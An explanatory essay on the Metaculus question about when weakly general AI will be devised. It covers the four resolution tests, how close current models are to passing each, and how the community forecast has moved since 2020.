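# Forecasting the date of weakly general AI

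## What the question asks and how it is settled

Metaculus is a forecasting website that combines its users' probabilities for future events into a single forecast, called the community prediction. Since January 2020 it has carried the question *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020), and about 1,800 people have entered a forecast. Anthony, who goes by his first name on the site, asked when such a system would be "devised, tested, and publicly announced", and gave forecasters until 1 January 2200 to answer.

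Anthony's introduction, reproduced in Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020), begins with the wide disagreement among experts. In one survey, half of the AI researchers gave even odds of "high level machine intelligence" by 2040, while a fifth did not expect even odds until 2100 or later. The middle half of the pooled forecast from another survey ran from 2040 to well past 2100. Anthony hoped that a crowd of forecasters could narrow this range. A forecast of "general intelligence" can be scored only if people can agree that it has arrived, so he substituted four tests that he thought a typical college-educated person could easily complete. For this question, a weakly general AI is one unified software system that passes all four tests, even if it cannot hold a job or drive a car.

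### The four tests

The written rules that decide whether and on what date a forecasting question is settled are its resolution criteria. In the March 2023 copy from Our World in Data, the system must meet these four:

1. It can reliably pass a Turing test "of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize".
2. It scores 90% or more on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, such as the Winogrande set, or on a comparable set on which humans score at least 90%.
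3. It reaches the 75th percentile of that year's students on the full mathematics section of a standard SAT exam from about 2015 to 2020, working only from images of the exam pages. (This copy also has a limit on SAT exams in the training data, which Metaculus later dropped.)
4. It can learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from visual inputs and standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms, on the equivalent of less than 100 hours of real-time play.

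The Turing test is the vaguest of these. A judge holds a typed conversation and tries to tell whether the other party is a person or a machine. From 1991 Hugh Loebner oversaw a yearly contest of this kind, with a bronze prize for the best imitation. The silver prize was for a program that could get through a longer version and fool at least half of the judges, and IOL's *UK university holds AI test* reported that none had yet done so. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* recounts that the organisers held the last contest in 2019, in a format without judges, so the silver prize can no longer be won.

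The words "of the type" mean that a system does not need the medal, only a performance that would have earned it. (Metaculus also had a question about the medal itself, *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021), and resolved it as "Ambiguous", presumably because nobody was left to award one.) This leaves open who the judges are, but Metaculus's administrators have stated that they have in mind an adversarial test with reasonably well-informed judges, so a chatbot that only convinces casual members of the public for five minutes would not qualify. Their reason was that judges in old Loebner transcripts had asked the chatbots Winograd schema questions, which a casual member of the public would be unlikely to think of.

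*On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* rates this the hardest of the four tests because it is the only adversarial one. That seems right as far as the design goes, since judges can learn what gives a machine away, while an old maths exam stays the same however good the examinees become. Even so, the community prediction in Metaculus' *Will the "silver" Turing Test be passed by 2026?* stood at 60% after forecasting closed.

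The criterion includes the word "reliably" but doesn't specify how often a program must succeed. Suppose each judge talks to a person and a program side by side and has to pick out the person. A program indistinguishable from a human would fool each judge half the time. With four judges, it would fool at least two with probability 11/16, or about 69%, so even a perfect imitator would fail nearly one such contest in three. Pooling many conversations would be a more sensible check than any single contest.

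The second test uses Winograd schemas. A Winograd schema is a sentence with a pronoun that could refer to either of two things, and changing one word changes the answer. In "The trophy does not fit in the suitcase because it is too big", "it" is the trophy; if "big" is replaced with "small", "it" is the suitcase. Grammar doesn't settle which, so the reader has to know something about how objects fit into containers. Winogrande is a large collection of these puzzles, from which its makers tried to filter out those that a program could guess from word associations. Each puzzle has two options, so guessing scores about 50%, and a system that scores 90% performs like one that knows four answers in five and guesses the rest.

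The SAT is an American university entrance exam with a mathematics section scored from 200 to 800. Anthony gave 600 as the 75th-percentile score for 2016. About three in four test-takers score no higher, so "easily completable by a typical college-educated human" is a rather generous description. Some of the problems include a graph or a geometric figure. Because the system is given only page images, it has to read these itself, without a person describing them in text.

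*Montezuma's Revenge* is a 1980s game in which the player climbs around an underground pyramid, collecting keys and dodging skulls. Points are rare, so a program that learns by trial and error, repeating whatever raised its score, can play for a very long time without learning what to do. This makes the limit of 100 hours, or 21.6 million frames at 60 frames a second, a serious constraint for such a program. The word "equivalent" allows a program to play faster than real time, as long as the hours of game add up to less than 100. The limit covers only play, so a system may have been trained on walkthroughs of the game beforehand, as a large language model trained on the web almost certainly has.

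### One system, four passes

Four separate programs that each passed one test would not resolve the question. Anthony asked for a system integrated enough that it can, for example, explain its reasoning on an SAT problem or a Winograd question, or report its progress and name objects on the screen while it plays a game. He wanted to exclude a set of specialist programs cobbled together behind one front end, such as a chatbot that passes the controls to a separately trained game-playing program. He said he did not mean the requirement as a further test of introspection.

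The clause seems to let a developer fine-tune a large language model, which means training it further, on SAT problems, Winograd schemas and the game. The same network weights would then handle all three, with no separate game module, and the system could talk about what it was doing. Critics of the question have used this case to argue that a pass would prove little about generality. They are probably right, although extra training on one task tends to make a network worse at unrelated ones, and the fine-tuned system would still have to convince the Turing test judges. Because fine-tuning is a shortcut to passing, it is also a reason to forecast an earlier date.

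The clause is harder to apply to a language model running inside software that gives it a notebook, a memory and the means to write and run code. These general-purpose tools look compatible with "a single system applicable to many problems". A model that writes a game-playing program, trains it and has it play is much closer to the cobbled-together case, though reasonable people could disagree. Anthony wrote the clause in 2020, before such set-ups were common.

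### Who decides, and which date counts

A direct demonstration of a system that meets the criteria settles the question. So does a "confident credible statement by its developers" that an existing system can meet them. No outside body has to check the claim, so a credible press release from a company could in principle be enough.

If there is a dispute, a panel of Anthony and two AI experts he chooses in good faith decides by majority vote. A dispute seems likely, because the Turing criterion leaves much to judgement. A forecaster therefore has to estimate both what the systems can do and how strictly the panel would read the rules.

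The question resolves to the first date on which the system "(subsequently judged to satisfy the criteria)" and its capabilities were publicly described in a talk, press release, paper or other public report. Suppose a company announces a model on 1 March, outside researchers show in November that it can explore all 24 rooms, and the panel votes in its favour the following February. The question then resolves to 1 March.

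If the March announcement did not mention anything like video games, someone could still argue for November, on the grounds that the company had not yet described the relevant capability. The phrase "subsequently judged" favours March. But if the researchers had fine-tuned the model to get it through the game, the fine-tuned version would arguably be a new system, with a date in November.

Developers have little commercial reason to test their models on a forty-year-old Atari game, so a qualifying system could exist for months or years before anyone ran all four tests on it. Under the rule, that delay would postpone the settlement without changing the date, so the correct date may already have passed while the question is still open.

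### Changes to the wording

The settlement rules above are those of March 2023. The text has changed at least twice since 2020, so anyone making a forecast should first compare them with the live question page.

The first version of the question used these tests to define "an artificial general intelligence". By March 2023 the term had become "weakly general" AI. The new name corrected a misleading label but did not make the tests harder or easier. Anyone who quoted the early forecasts as predictions of human-level AI was mistaken, because the forecasts were only about a chat, two exams and a video game.

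The other change came later and was substantive. Until at least March 2023, the system's training data could include fewer than ten SAT exams, along with other mathematics problems that were arguably distinct from SAT exams. The later wording dropped this limit. Under the old rule, a strict panel could have disqualified almost any large language model, because developers train these models on huge amounts of web text and would struggle to show that it contained fewer than ten SAT exams. The change removed a reason to disqualify systems that could plainly do the mathematics. It also means that forecasts from before and after the change are about slightly different events.

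### The stronger question

Metaculus has a separate question on the first "general AI system", without the "weakly", and news reports can easily confuse the two. Manifold, another forecasting site, has a copy of that question with the full criteria, titled *When will the first general AI system be devised*. Its Turing test lasts two hours, allows images and audio as well as text, and uses judges who are told to unmask the machine. The system must also be able to direct suitable robot hardware to assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 from human-readable instructions. It must score at least 75% in every subject and 90% on average on a broad question-and-answer set by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, and solve 90% of the interview-level programming problems in the APPS benchmark with a single answer to each. The standard of comparison is also higher, since these are tasks that "at least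 some humans" can complete. The stronger question is more lenient in one respect, because a single well-designed demonstration is enough for the Turing test and for the robot task.

### Reading a forecast of a date

A forecast of a date spreads probability over many possible dates, and Metaculus summarizes it with three. The forecast gives the event a 25% chance of happening by the lower quartile, 50% by the median and 75% by the upper quartile. An average would work badly because some of the probability is not tied to specific dates. At the end of August 2025, for example, Metaculus showed 2.3% on dates after 2200. The hazard rate is the chance that the event happens in the next period, given that it has not happened yet.

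An invented forecast made on 1 January puts 25% on the first year, 25% on the second, 12.5% on each of the third and fourth, and 25% on anything later. Its lower quartile is the end of the first year, its median the end of the second, and its upper quartile the end of the fourth. The hazard rate is 25% for the first year and one third for the second, because 25 of the remaining 75 percentage points fall in the second year.

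If the first year passes without the event, a forecaster who has learned nothing else should remove the 25 points assigned to that year and scale up the remaining 75 to total 100. The new median is the date by which half of those 75 points, or 37.5, have accumulated since the end of the first year. That date is the end of the third year, so the median is now a year later even though the forecaster is no more pessimistic about the pace of AI.

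On 26 October 2026, Metaculus showed a median of 3 September 2027, with quartiles at 23 September 2026 and 1 November 2029. The lower quartile was a month in the past. Some of that may come from users who never updated old forecasts. But under the dating rule, it is coherent to put probability on past dates, because a system that is already public may turn out to qualify.

The same rule complicates the crossing-out step, because nobody can be sure that a year passed without the event. It helps to estimate separately the chance that some existing system already qualifies and the hazard rate for future systems. If the first is 20% and the second is 40% for the coming year, the chance of a date no later than a year from now is 20% plus 40% of the remaining 80%, or 52%.

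## Which of the four tests have been passed

Language models have met the Winograd and SAT standards, apart from minor objections to how developers ran the tests. They have also fooled ordinary people in Turing tests of up to 15 minutes, which may or may not be enough. Nobody appears to have published a run in which a program of any kind explored all 24 rooms of *Montezuma's Revenge* within 100 hours of play, using only the screen and the standard controls. The game may still be too hard, or perhaps nobody with a strong model has made a serious attempt.

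### The Turing test

*On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)*, a post from May 2023, describes the last traditional Loebner contest, held in 2018. The final had four judges, four programs and four human participants. In each of four rounds, a judge questioned one program and one person by text for 25 minutes, so each program competing for the silver medal faced 100 minutes of questioning. Steve Worswick's chatbot Mitsuku won the bronze prize that year but was far from winning silver. According to the post, even an unpractised judge could usually spot a program within two minutes, and a silver-standard system by July 2024 was hard to imagine.

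That was probably too confident about the judges. *Who are you?* (2026) cites a game in which more than 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with either a person or a language model playing a character. Players talking to a model recognised it only 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), by the cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, reports a more careful experiment that also used the three-party format of the Loebner finals. Each judge chatted with a person and a program at the same time, on a split screen, for five minutes, and then had to say which was the person. A program that judges pick more than half the time seems more human to them than the people it plays against.

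*Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* (Dolan, 2026) reports that 126 students and 158 paid online volunteers took part in the Turing test, some as judges and some as the humans to be identified. Some models were told only that they were in a Turing test. Others got a persona prompt, which told them to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and slang. The peer-reviewed version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), reports that three models were judged human at least 50% of the time when suitably prompted. One of them, GPT-5, was tested in a later replication in which 205 new volunteers had 15 minutes instead of five.

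| Model | 5 minutes, no persona | 5 minutes, persona | 15 minutes, persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | 36% | 73% | not tested |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B (Meta) | 38% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | not tested | not tested | 59% |

The experiments also included ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, which won 23% of the short games and 17% of the long ones. These low win rates mean that the judges were paying attention and could identify a bad imitation. The extra ten minutes helped them against ELIZA but not against LLaMa.

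If GPT-5 fools each judge with probability 0.59, independently of the others, its chance of fooling at least two of four and winning silver is 1 − 0.41⁴ − 4 × 0.59 × 0.41³, or about 81%. A perfect imitator, which would fool each judge half the time, would have a 69% chance, and GPT-4.5 without its persona would have about a 45% chance. So with judges like these volunteers, a prompted model would win silver more often than not.

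A strict judge could object to the persona, because the experimenters wrote it and the models did much worse without it. Bergen himself said that the models can appear human but may be less able to work out what that takes. I don't think this matters for the Metaculus question.

Loebner entrants designed their chatbots to pass as people, and a system prompted to play a character is still the same system. Worswick had noticed that showing too much knowledge reveals that a program isn't human, for example when it correctly states the exact population of Norway. The persona also addresses this problem, because an introverted young person can plausibly give short replies and not know things.

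The choice of judges is a more serious objection. Most of the volunteers made small talk about daily life, opinions and feelings, which is hardly adversarial, and they tended to take typing errors and gaps in knowledge as signs of a person. Judges seem to do better when they share something with the human participant. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* reports that the students did slightly better than the online volunteers, possibly because they could ask each other about the campus. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) describes a Turing test among rock climbers in which a model got the slang and the facts right but could not talk convincingly about the physical side of climbing. But the same paper reports that a model passed in Finnish, which was chosen as a demanding case because models are trained on much less Finnish text.

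How expert the judges need to be is debatable. The Loebner judges of 2013 were four professors, but the 2014 judges included the television presenter James May, and the 2015 judges were two journalists, a film director and a writer. A lenient panel could say that educated laypeople are the "type" of judge the prize used. Metaculus's administrators asked for reasonably well-informed judges, and nobody seems to have published a 25-minute test of a current model with judges of that sort.

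The date depends a good deal on how a panel reads the Turing criterion. In a copy from November 2025, Metaculus showed 175 forecasters' predictions for a "long, informed, adversarial" Turing test, with a median of May 2029 and a lower quartile of November 2026. That test is stricter than the silver standard, but a panel that leaned towards it could add years to a forecast that treats the Turing criterion as already met.

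### Winograd schemas

Winogrande collected about 44,000 puzzles and measured human accuracy at 94%. The best program it tested in 2019 scored 79.1%. A language model first trained on these puzzles scored 90.1% on the original Winograd set of 273 schemas, but Winogrande describes that set as too easy to solve by word association, and the resolution criteria require a "robust" version.

Google's ST-MoE model passed 90% on Winogrande in 2022, scoring 96.1%. Google had fine-tuned it on Winogrande's training puzzles, so the score is weak evidence of what a general system could do. A general-purpose model passed 90% in May 2023, when Google reported that PaLM 2 had scored 90.9% with only a few example puzzles in its prompt. OpenAI's better-known models had fallen short, with GPT-3 scoring 77.7% in 2020 and GPT-4 scoring 87.5% in March 2023.

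A strict judge would worry about contamination, meaning that the test questions, and perhaps the answers, were in the training data. OpenAI searched GPT-3's training text and found 132 of the 273 original schemas in it. Winogrande's makers kept the answers to their test set private, but developers usually report results on a separate validation set whose answers have been public since 2019.

The objection is easy to meet, because anyone can write a hundred new schemas in a few days and test a current model on them. A model that can converse competently for 15 minutes is unlikely to misunderstand what "it" refers to. But if people score only 94%, some of the schemas are probably ambiguous or have a wrong answer recorded, so even a very good system would exceed 90% by only a few points.

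### The SAT mathematics section

GPT-4 scored 700 out of 800 on the SAT mathematics section in OpenAI's tests of March 2023, around the 89th percentile. The standard is the 75th percentile, or about 600. GPT-3.5, its predecessor, had scored 590, just below the standard.

The criterion requires the system to work only from images of the exam pages, but OpenAI gave GPT-4 the questions as text and added a picture where a question needed one. Since then, developers have made models that read whole photographed pages, but they have also moved on to much harder mathematics. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. An official SAT score from page images alone is hard to find, mostly because such a result would no longer be impressive.

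The remaining risk is that a model misreads a graph or a geometric figure. The SAT of those years had 58 mathematics questions, and answering about two thirds of them correctly was usually enough for a score of 600. A model could get ten questions wrong by misreading figures, answer the other 48 correctly, and still pass comfortably. A panel that insisted on the exact format could run the test in an afternoon.

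### *Montezuma's Revenge*

Programs that play Atari games usually choose a new action every four frames, so the limit of 21.6 million frames allows 5.4 million decisions. The table compares this limit with the amount of play four such programs used.

| Program | Year | Frames of play | Hours at 60 frames a second | Multiple of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random Network Distillation (OpenAI) | 2018 | about 2 billion | about 9,300 | 93 |
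| Agent57 (DeepMind) | 2020 | nearly 80 billion | about 370,000 | 3,700 |
| MEME (DeepMind) | 2022 | 390 million | about 1,800 | 18 |
| Wayfarer (University of Alberta) | 2026 | 200 million | about 930 | 9 |

Random Network Distillation rewards the program for seeing unfamiliar screens. A second network predicts the output of a fixed, random network for each screen, and its error is large for screens it has rarely seen, so a large error marks a screen as unfamiliar. OpenAI reported that the program sometimes found all 24 rooms. Programs have therefore been able to do the exploration since 2018, and the test is hard because of its time limit. The figures for Agent57 and MEME are the number of frames they needed to beat a human reference score on all 57 games of a standard set, so they overstate the number needed for this one game.

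Go-Explore, which Uber's researchers introduced in 2019, keeps a list of the places it has reached, returns to a promising one and explores from there. It got much further into the game than earlier programs but used more than a billion frames. Its first version returned to a place by reloading a saved state of the emulator, the software that imitates the Atari console. A human player has no control that does this, so a strict judge could say it violates the requirement of "standard controls".

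Wayfarer, the most recent of the four programs, is the closest to the limit. Lintunen and Machado (2026), in *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options*, built it around "options", which are skills that last for many actions, such as crossing a room or going down a ladder. Reaching the first key takes about 70 decisions, and the program gets no points on the way, so it would rarely get there by pressing buttons at random. With options, it needs only a handful of decisions.

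Wayfarer finds these skills by itself. One network learns which features of the screen change slowly as the program moves about, because these features tend to mark regions of the game that are hard to travel between. A second network learns skills that raise or lower each feature, which moves the character from one region to another. A third learns from the game's points when to use a skill and when to press a single button. The skills take the program to new places, and the screens from those places improve the first network.

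Wayfarer's median score over five runs was 5,108 points, compared with 4,753 for the human reference. DreamerV3, a strong program that learns partly from imagined play, scored 2,524. Three older programs scored zero. But these scores are averages over the last tenth of training, and the 100 hours end after the first 11%. Wayfarer's mean score was only 4,187, so some of its runs scored well below the median.

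A high score doesn't show that a program visited every room, either. Lintunen and Machado explain that a player can finish the first level after visiting only 15 of the 24 rooms, and a program that learns from points has little reason to visit the other nine. Some rooms are also dark unless the player has found a torch. The criterion doesn't specify whether the system must visit all the rooms in a single game or can spread the visits over many. In a single game, the player would have to seek out every room and save the one that ends the level for last.

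One finding suggests that faster learning is possible. After less than four hours of play, Wayfarer had learned skills in the first room that also let it use ropes and avoid deadly skulls in rooms it had never seen. Even so, a ninefold gap remains. A program like Wayfarer also cannot chat or sit an exam, so exploring all 24 rooms would not resolve the question.

#### Language models as players

A language model would approach the game quite differently. Its training data probably includes walkthroughs, so it can use the fact that the key opens the door and plan a route through the rooms before it moves. It would still need accurate vision and timing. A jump that starts a few frames late kills the character, and models have been poor at turning a picture of a screen into exact positions.

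The published attempts are few and don't match the criterion well. *TextAtari* (2025) tested language-model agents on 23 Atari games, including *Montezuma's Revenge*, for up to 100,000 frames (28 minutes at 60 frames a second). The agents worked from text descriptions, but the criterion requires visual input. VideoGameBench (2025) did use screen images, from a set of mostly 1990s games. The best model at the time completed 0.48% of the benchmark, or 1.6% of an easier version that paused the game while waiting for the model's next action, but the models tested are now old. Forecasters on Metaculus' *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021) could see a related question, on which the crowd expected the best score on a selected part of VideoGameBench to be 48.5% in January 2028, with quartiles of 23.5% and 80.4%.

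Language models have done better at slow games. In May 2025 Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro finished *Pokémon Blue*, using software that an independent engineer had built around it. The game takes many hours and needs planning and memory, but unlike in *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player can take as long as needed over each move.

ARC-AGI-3, a set of small puzzle games that people can solve, gives newer evidence on learning unfamiliar games. The games come without instructions, so a system has to work them out by trying things. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs it, reported a best score of about 0.5% at launch in March 2026. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard software and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own method of managing the model's memory. A model that can discover the rules of new games should easily learn how a famous old game works.

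This is good evidence about exploration and planning, but much weaker evidence about *Montezuma's Revenge* as a whole. The ARC-AGI-3 games are turn-based and use a coarse grid, so a model has unlimited time to choose each move and never has to time a jump. The gap between the two scores also shows how much the surrounding software matters, and somebody would have to build and test such software for the Atari game.

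Pausing the emulator would remove much of the time pressure, and the criterion seems to allow it, because the limit applies to hours of game time. At an assumed one cent per decision, half an hour of play (27,000 decisions) would cost $270, and the full 100 hours would cost $54,000. At one second per decision, the full 100 hours would take about nine weeks. These sums are small for an AI company, though not for a hobbyist, and a model could save most of the cost and time by choosing several actions at once.

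### Is the Atari game all that remains?

Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school who writes about AI, argued in February 2026 that AI models had passed three of the four tests. Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) reports his claim that GPT-4.5 had passed the weak Turing test, GPT-3 the Winograd test and GPT-4 the SAT, which left only a classic Atari game. Blockchain.News' *Weak AGI Criteria Debate* (2026) reports that he repeated the claim in March.

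Mollick is roughly right about which test is furthest from a published pass, but the list overstates some of the results. GPT-3 did not reach 90% on Winogrande, although later models did. GPT-4 reached the SAT score, but not from page images alone. GPT-4.5 passed a five-minute test with lay judges, which is the weakest defensible version of a Loebner contest. The first two gaps are trivial by now, but the third could delay resolution if the panel is strict.

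The news items also add errors that make the Atari test look easier than it is. One suggests that the remaining game could be *Breakout* or *Space Invaders* and says that DeepMind's program DQN mastered Atari games in 2015. DQN did play those two games very well, but Lintunen and Machado report a median score of zero for it on *Montezuma's Revenge*. The same item describes the SAT standard as about 75% accuracy, when it is the 75th percentile of students.

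Mollick's list also includes three different models, but the question requires a single system. No developer seems to have put one system through all four tests or claimed that it could pass them. GPT-5 is probably the best-documented candidate because it has a published 15-minute Turing test result. It also belongs to a later generation than the models that passed the two exams, so it would very likely pass both. Its developer would still have to show that it can play the game, and that the same system can both play and hold a conversation.

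### No attempt, or no ability?

No one has published a pass, but this is weak evidence that no system can pass the test, because AI companies and most other people have little reason to try. Researchers who study trial-and-error learning want to test a learning method, and using a language model that has read the walkthrough would spoil the experiment. Hobbyists who try and fail mostly don't write it up.

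The fact that nobody has shown a system passing the game within the limit is only weak evidence that none can, if a demonstration was unlikely anyway. Suppose a forecaster starts with a 50% chance that some public system could pass, and a 20% chance that someone would have shown it by now if so. Without a demonstration, the estimate falls only to 0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5), or 44%. If the chance of a demonstration were 80%, the estimate would fall to 17%.

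The right figure has probably risen during 2026. Mollick told his large audience that one old video game stood between current models and a well-known milestone, which makes the game an attractive project for someone with spare computing time. After such publicity, each month without a result is stronger evidence than a month without one in 2024. It is still weak evidence, because new models keep arriving and an attempt with last spring's model is a poor guide to what this autumn's can do.

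A failed attempt would be far more informative than no reported attempt if it used a current model, a paused emulator, and software for memory and planning, and recorded where the character died. If the model kept misjudging jumps in the first few rooms, the obstacle would be vision and timing, and a forecaster would have reason to wait for better models. If it reached 20 rooms before the money ran out, the obstacle would be a lack of effort, and a pass could follow within weeks of somebody paying for it.

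The related Metaculus question on *Montezuma's Revenge* gives reason to be cautious about relying on the crowd here. Its forecasters predict when an AI will learn the game in less than 30 minutes, which is 1/200 of the limit for weakly general AI. In November 2025, the combined estimate of 62 forecasters was 29 April 2026. Half a year after that date, Lintunen and Machado presented Wayfarer as the best program of its kind, but it had trained for the equivalent of about 930 hours.

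## How the crowd's estimate has moved since 2020

In early 2020 the community prediction for weakly general AI had a median of about 2050. Three years later the median was January 2026. In October 2026, after that date had passed, the median was September 2027. News about AI probably explains the biggest of these moves. But the median also moves when time passes without a resolution or the mix of forecasters changes, and neither is evidence about how fast AI is improving.

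### How Metaculus combines forecasts

A Metaculus user's forecast stands until the user changes or withdraws it. Metaculus pools the standing forecasts, giving more weight to recent ones and leaving out bots by default. *Wisdom of the crowd vs the best of the best*, a post by a Metaculus employee, explains that a forecast loses weight when other people forecast after it, not simply as it gets older. A year-old forecast on a question that gets few forecasts can therefore count as much as a day-old forecast on one that gets many.

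According to an older description of the rule, each standing forecast has a weight proportional to e^√n, where n is its position in order from oldest (n = 1) to newest. With 1,800 forecasts, the newest 60 would carry about half of the weight and the newest 190 about nine tenths. Metaculus may have since changed the formula; its *Less Noise, More Truth* mentions only a "time-weighted aggregation". If the old rule is still roughly right, most of the 1,800 forecasters have almost no influence, and a few dozen active users can move the median by months.

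On a yes-or-no question, Metaculus's community prediction is a weighted median of users' probabilities. On a date question, each user enters a probability curve over possible dates, and Metaculus averages the curves and takes the median and quartiles from the result.

The median of such an average can jump. Suppose that users with 45% of the weight are sure of a date in 2026 and the rest are sure of 2030, so the median is in 2030. If users with another 10% of the weight switch to 2026, the median moves by four years, although users with 90% of the weight haven't changed their minds.

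Old forecasts are a known problem. Metaculus' *Now You Can Reaffirm Your Predictions* introduced a button for re-entering an unchanged forecast as a new one, and in June 2025 Metaculus announced changes to how it automatically withdraws predictions. The median can move when old forecasts leave the pool, even if nobody enters a new one.

### What the scoring rewards

According to Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, every score starts from a logarithm, which for a date question is ln f(x), where x is the correct date and f(x) is the height of the forecaster's probability curve at that date. Forecasters score best on average by entering what they really believe. The baseline score compares the forecaster's result with a flat curve's, and the peer score compares it with everyone else's.

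Metaculus averages a forecaster's score over the whole time from a question's opening to its scheduled close, and defends this as an incentive to keep updating. If a question resolves early, the remaining time counts as zero. This works well for a year-long question, but Anthony's question opened on 18 January 2020 and is due to close on 1 January 2200.

If the question resolves in September 2027, only 7.6 of its 180 years, or about 4%, will count toward a forecaster's score. The best possible baseline score on a date question is +183, so even a perfect forecaster who joined on the first day would finish with about +8. One who joined in October 2026 would get less than one point. Metaculus also has a "spot" score, which uses only the forecast in place at one chosen moment, but for this question that moment was 20 January 2020. People who keep their forecasts current presumably do so because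 the subject interests them.

Because the score is logarithmic, anyone who thinks that an existing system might qualify should also leave some probability on past dates. A curve with no probability on the correct date would score minus infinity, so Metaculus adds a thin uniform layer to every curve, which keeps the baseline score from falling below −230 before averaging. A forecaster who put no probability on dates before today would get that minimum score if the panel later settled on, say, March 2026.

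### The medians

The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* gives the first three medians in the table below. Most of the later ones come from saved copies of the question page, which can be older than their storage dates. A copy of Anthony's question stored in September 2025 lists 1,516 forecasters, and one stored that November lists 1,523. But Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, the same question under an old title, already had 1,531 on 22 December 2024. The total only grows, so both copies must be older than that. About 19 people a month joined in the seven months after that date, and at that rate the two copies date from late November or early December 2024.

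The date of the newest copy is also uncertain. One search listing dates it to 26 July 2026, but the Metaculus median that day was 23 August 2028. The copy has 682 comments, up from 617 on 20 June, which fits October better than July.

| Date of reading | Forecasters or comments | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile | Time from reading to median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | about 20 forecasters | – | about 2050 | – | 30 years |
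| Early 2022 | – | – | October 2042 | – | over 20 years |
| Early 2023 | 747 forecasters | – | January 2026 | – | nearly 3 years |
| Late 2024 (inferred) | 1,516 forecasters | 12 Dec 2025 | 12 Nov 2027 | 22 Jun 2032 | about 3 years |
| Late 2024 (inferred) | 1,523 forecasters | 25 Dec 2025 | 21 Oct 2027 | 30 Mar 2032 | nearly 3 years |
| 22 Dec 2024 | 1,531 forecasters | 29 Oct 2025 | 30 May 2027 | 30 Jan 2031 | 29 months |
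| 18 Jul 2025 | 1,663 forecasters | 28 Dec 2025 | 2 May 2027 | 9 May 2030 | 21 months |
| 31 Aug 2025 | 1,674 forecasters | 9 Jan 2026 | 19 Apr 2027 | 5 Jun 2030 | 20 months |
| 30 Oct 2025 | 565 comments | – | 17 Oct 2027 | – | 24 months |
| 20 Mar 2026 | – | – | 11 Apr 2028 | – | 25 months |
| 20 Jun 2026 | 617 comments | 11 Nov 2026 | 23 Jun 2028 | Mar 2032 | 24 months |
| 26 Jul 2026 | – | – | 23 Aug 2028 | – | 25 months |
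| 26 Oct 2026 | 682 comments | 23 Sep 2026 | 3 Sep 2027 | 1 Nov 2029 | 10 months |

The median moved only about seven years earlier between early 2020 and early 2022, though there is no reading from 2021. It may also have been slightly earlier than January 2026 at some point. The creator of the Manifold betting market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* quoted a Metaculus median of 18 October 2025 when opening it, but the market's page doesn't show when that was. One trader there bet against 2025 because of *Montezuma's Revenge* and the requirement for a unified system.

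### The passage of time and changes of mind

The median moved 16 months later in the 11 months from August 2025 to July 2026. It would have moved later even if forecasters had not grown more pessimistic, because ruling out the dates that passed shifts the median later. Removing those dates from the August 2025 forecast shows how much of a shift this alone produces.

In that forecast, 25% of the probability lay before 9 January 2026 and another 25% lay between then and 19 April 2027. If the second 25% was spread evenly, about 36% of the total lay before 26 July 2026. Removing that 36% leaves 64%, so the new median is the original forecast's 68% point, which falls in about July 2029 if the probability between the original median and upper quartile was also spread evenly.

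That calculation probably removes too much probability, because the August forecast already had some on dates that had passed. Extending the same daily rate backwards gives about 18% for those dates. Some forecasters may have intended this because they thought an existing system already qualified. If they kept that 18% and ruled out only the dates between the two readings, the new median would be about May 2028.

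The actual Metaculus median in July 2026 was 23 August 2028, between these two results. The passage of time alone can therefore explain the whole delay, without anyone having become more pessimistic about AI.

The median for the stronger question on "general AI" supports this reading. It was June 2033 in the October 2025 copy of Anthony's page, September 2032 on Longterm Wiki in March 2026, February 2033 on Metaculus in June, and October 2032 in July. Between October and July, it moved about eight months earlier, while the median for weakly general AI moved ten months later. If forecasters had lost confidence in AI progress generally, both medians should have moved later.

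The passage of time doesn't explain all of these shifts. Between 31 August and 30 October 2025 the median moved six months later, but ruling out the two months that had passed accounts for only about ten weeks of that. Between July and October 2026 it moved almost a year earlier, although the passage of time alone would have pushed it later.

### Which events fit the dates

The largest fall was between early 2022 and early 2023, when the median moved almost 17 years earlier. The Decoder says recent advances, especially in language models, were probably the cause. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023, which fits that explanation. GPT-4 also met the SAT score in the question. The median for the stronger question moved too, from mid-2057 to October 2031. But we can't separate the effect of one model from another's using two readings a year apart.

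The crowd had also grown, from about 20 forecasters in early 2020 to 747 in early 2023, so most of the people behind the January 2026 median had not contributed to the 2050 one. Some of the newcomers probably joined because ChatGPT had impressed them. The change in forecasters could therefore explain part of the fall, but the medians alone can't show how much.

The timing is much tighter in December 2024. The median moved almost five months earlier, from 21 October 2027 to 30 May 2027, while the number of forecasters grew by only eight. OpenAI announced its o3 model, with large gains on hard mathematics and reasoning tests, on 20 December, two days before the second reading. The announcement is a good candidate for the cause, and a few dozen active users revising their forecasts could have moved the median that fast. The link is still an inference, because the date of the first reading is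 an estimate and no forecaster's stated reason confirms the cause.

GPT-5 is a weaker explanation for the delay in autumn 2025. OpenAI released it on 7 August, and many commentators took it as a sign of slowing progress. But the median moved about two weeks earlier between July and the end of August, from 2 May 2027 in the July copy of Anthony's page to 19 April 2027. If disappointment with GPT-5 caused the later delay, the effect took more than three weeks to appear. A batch of withdrawn forecasts could also have caused the delay without any news.

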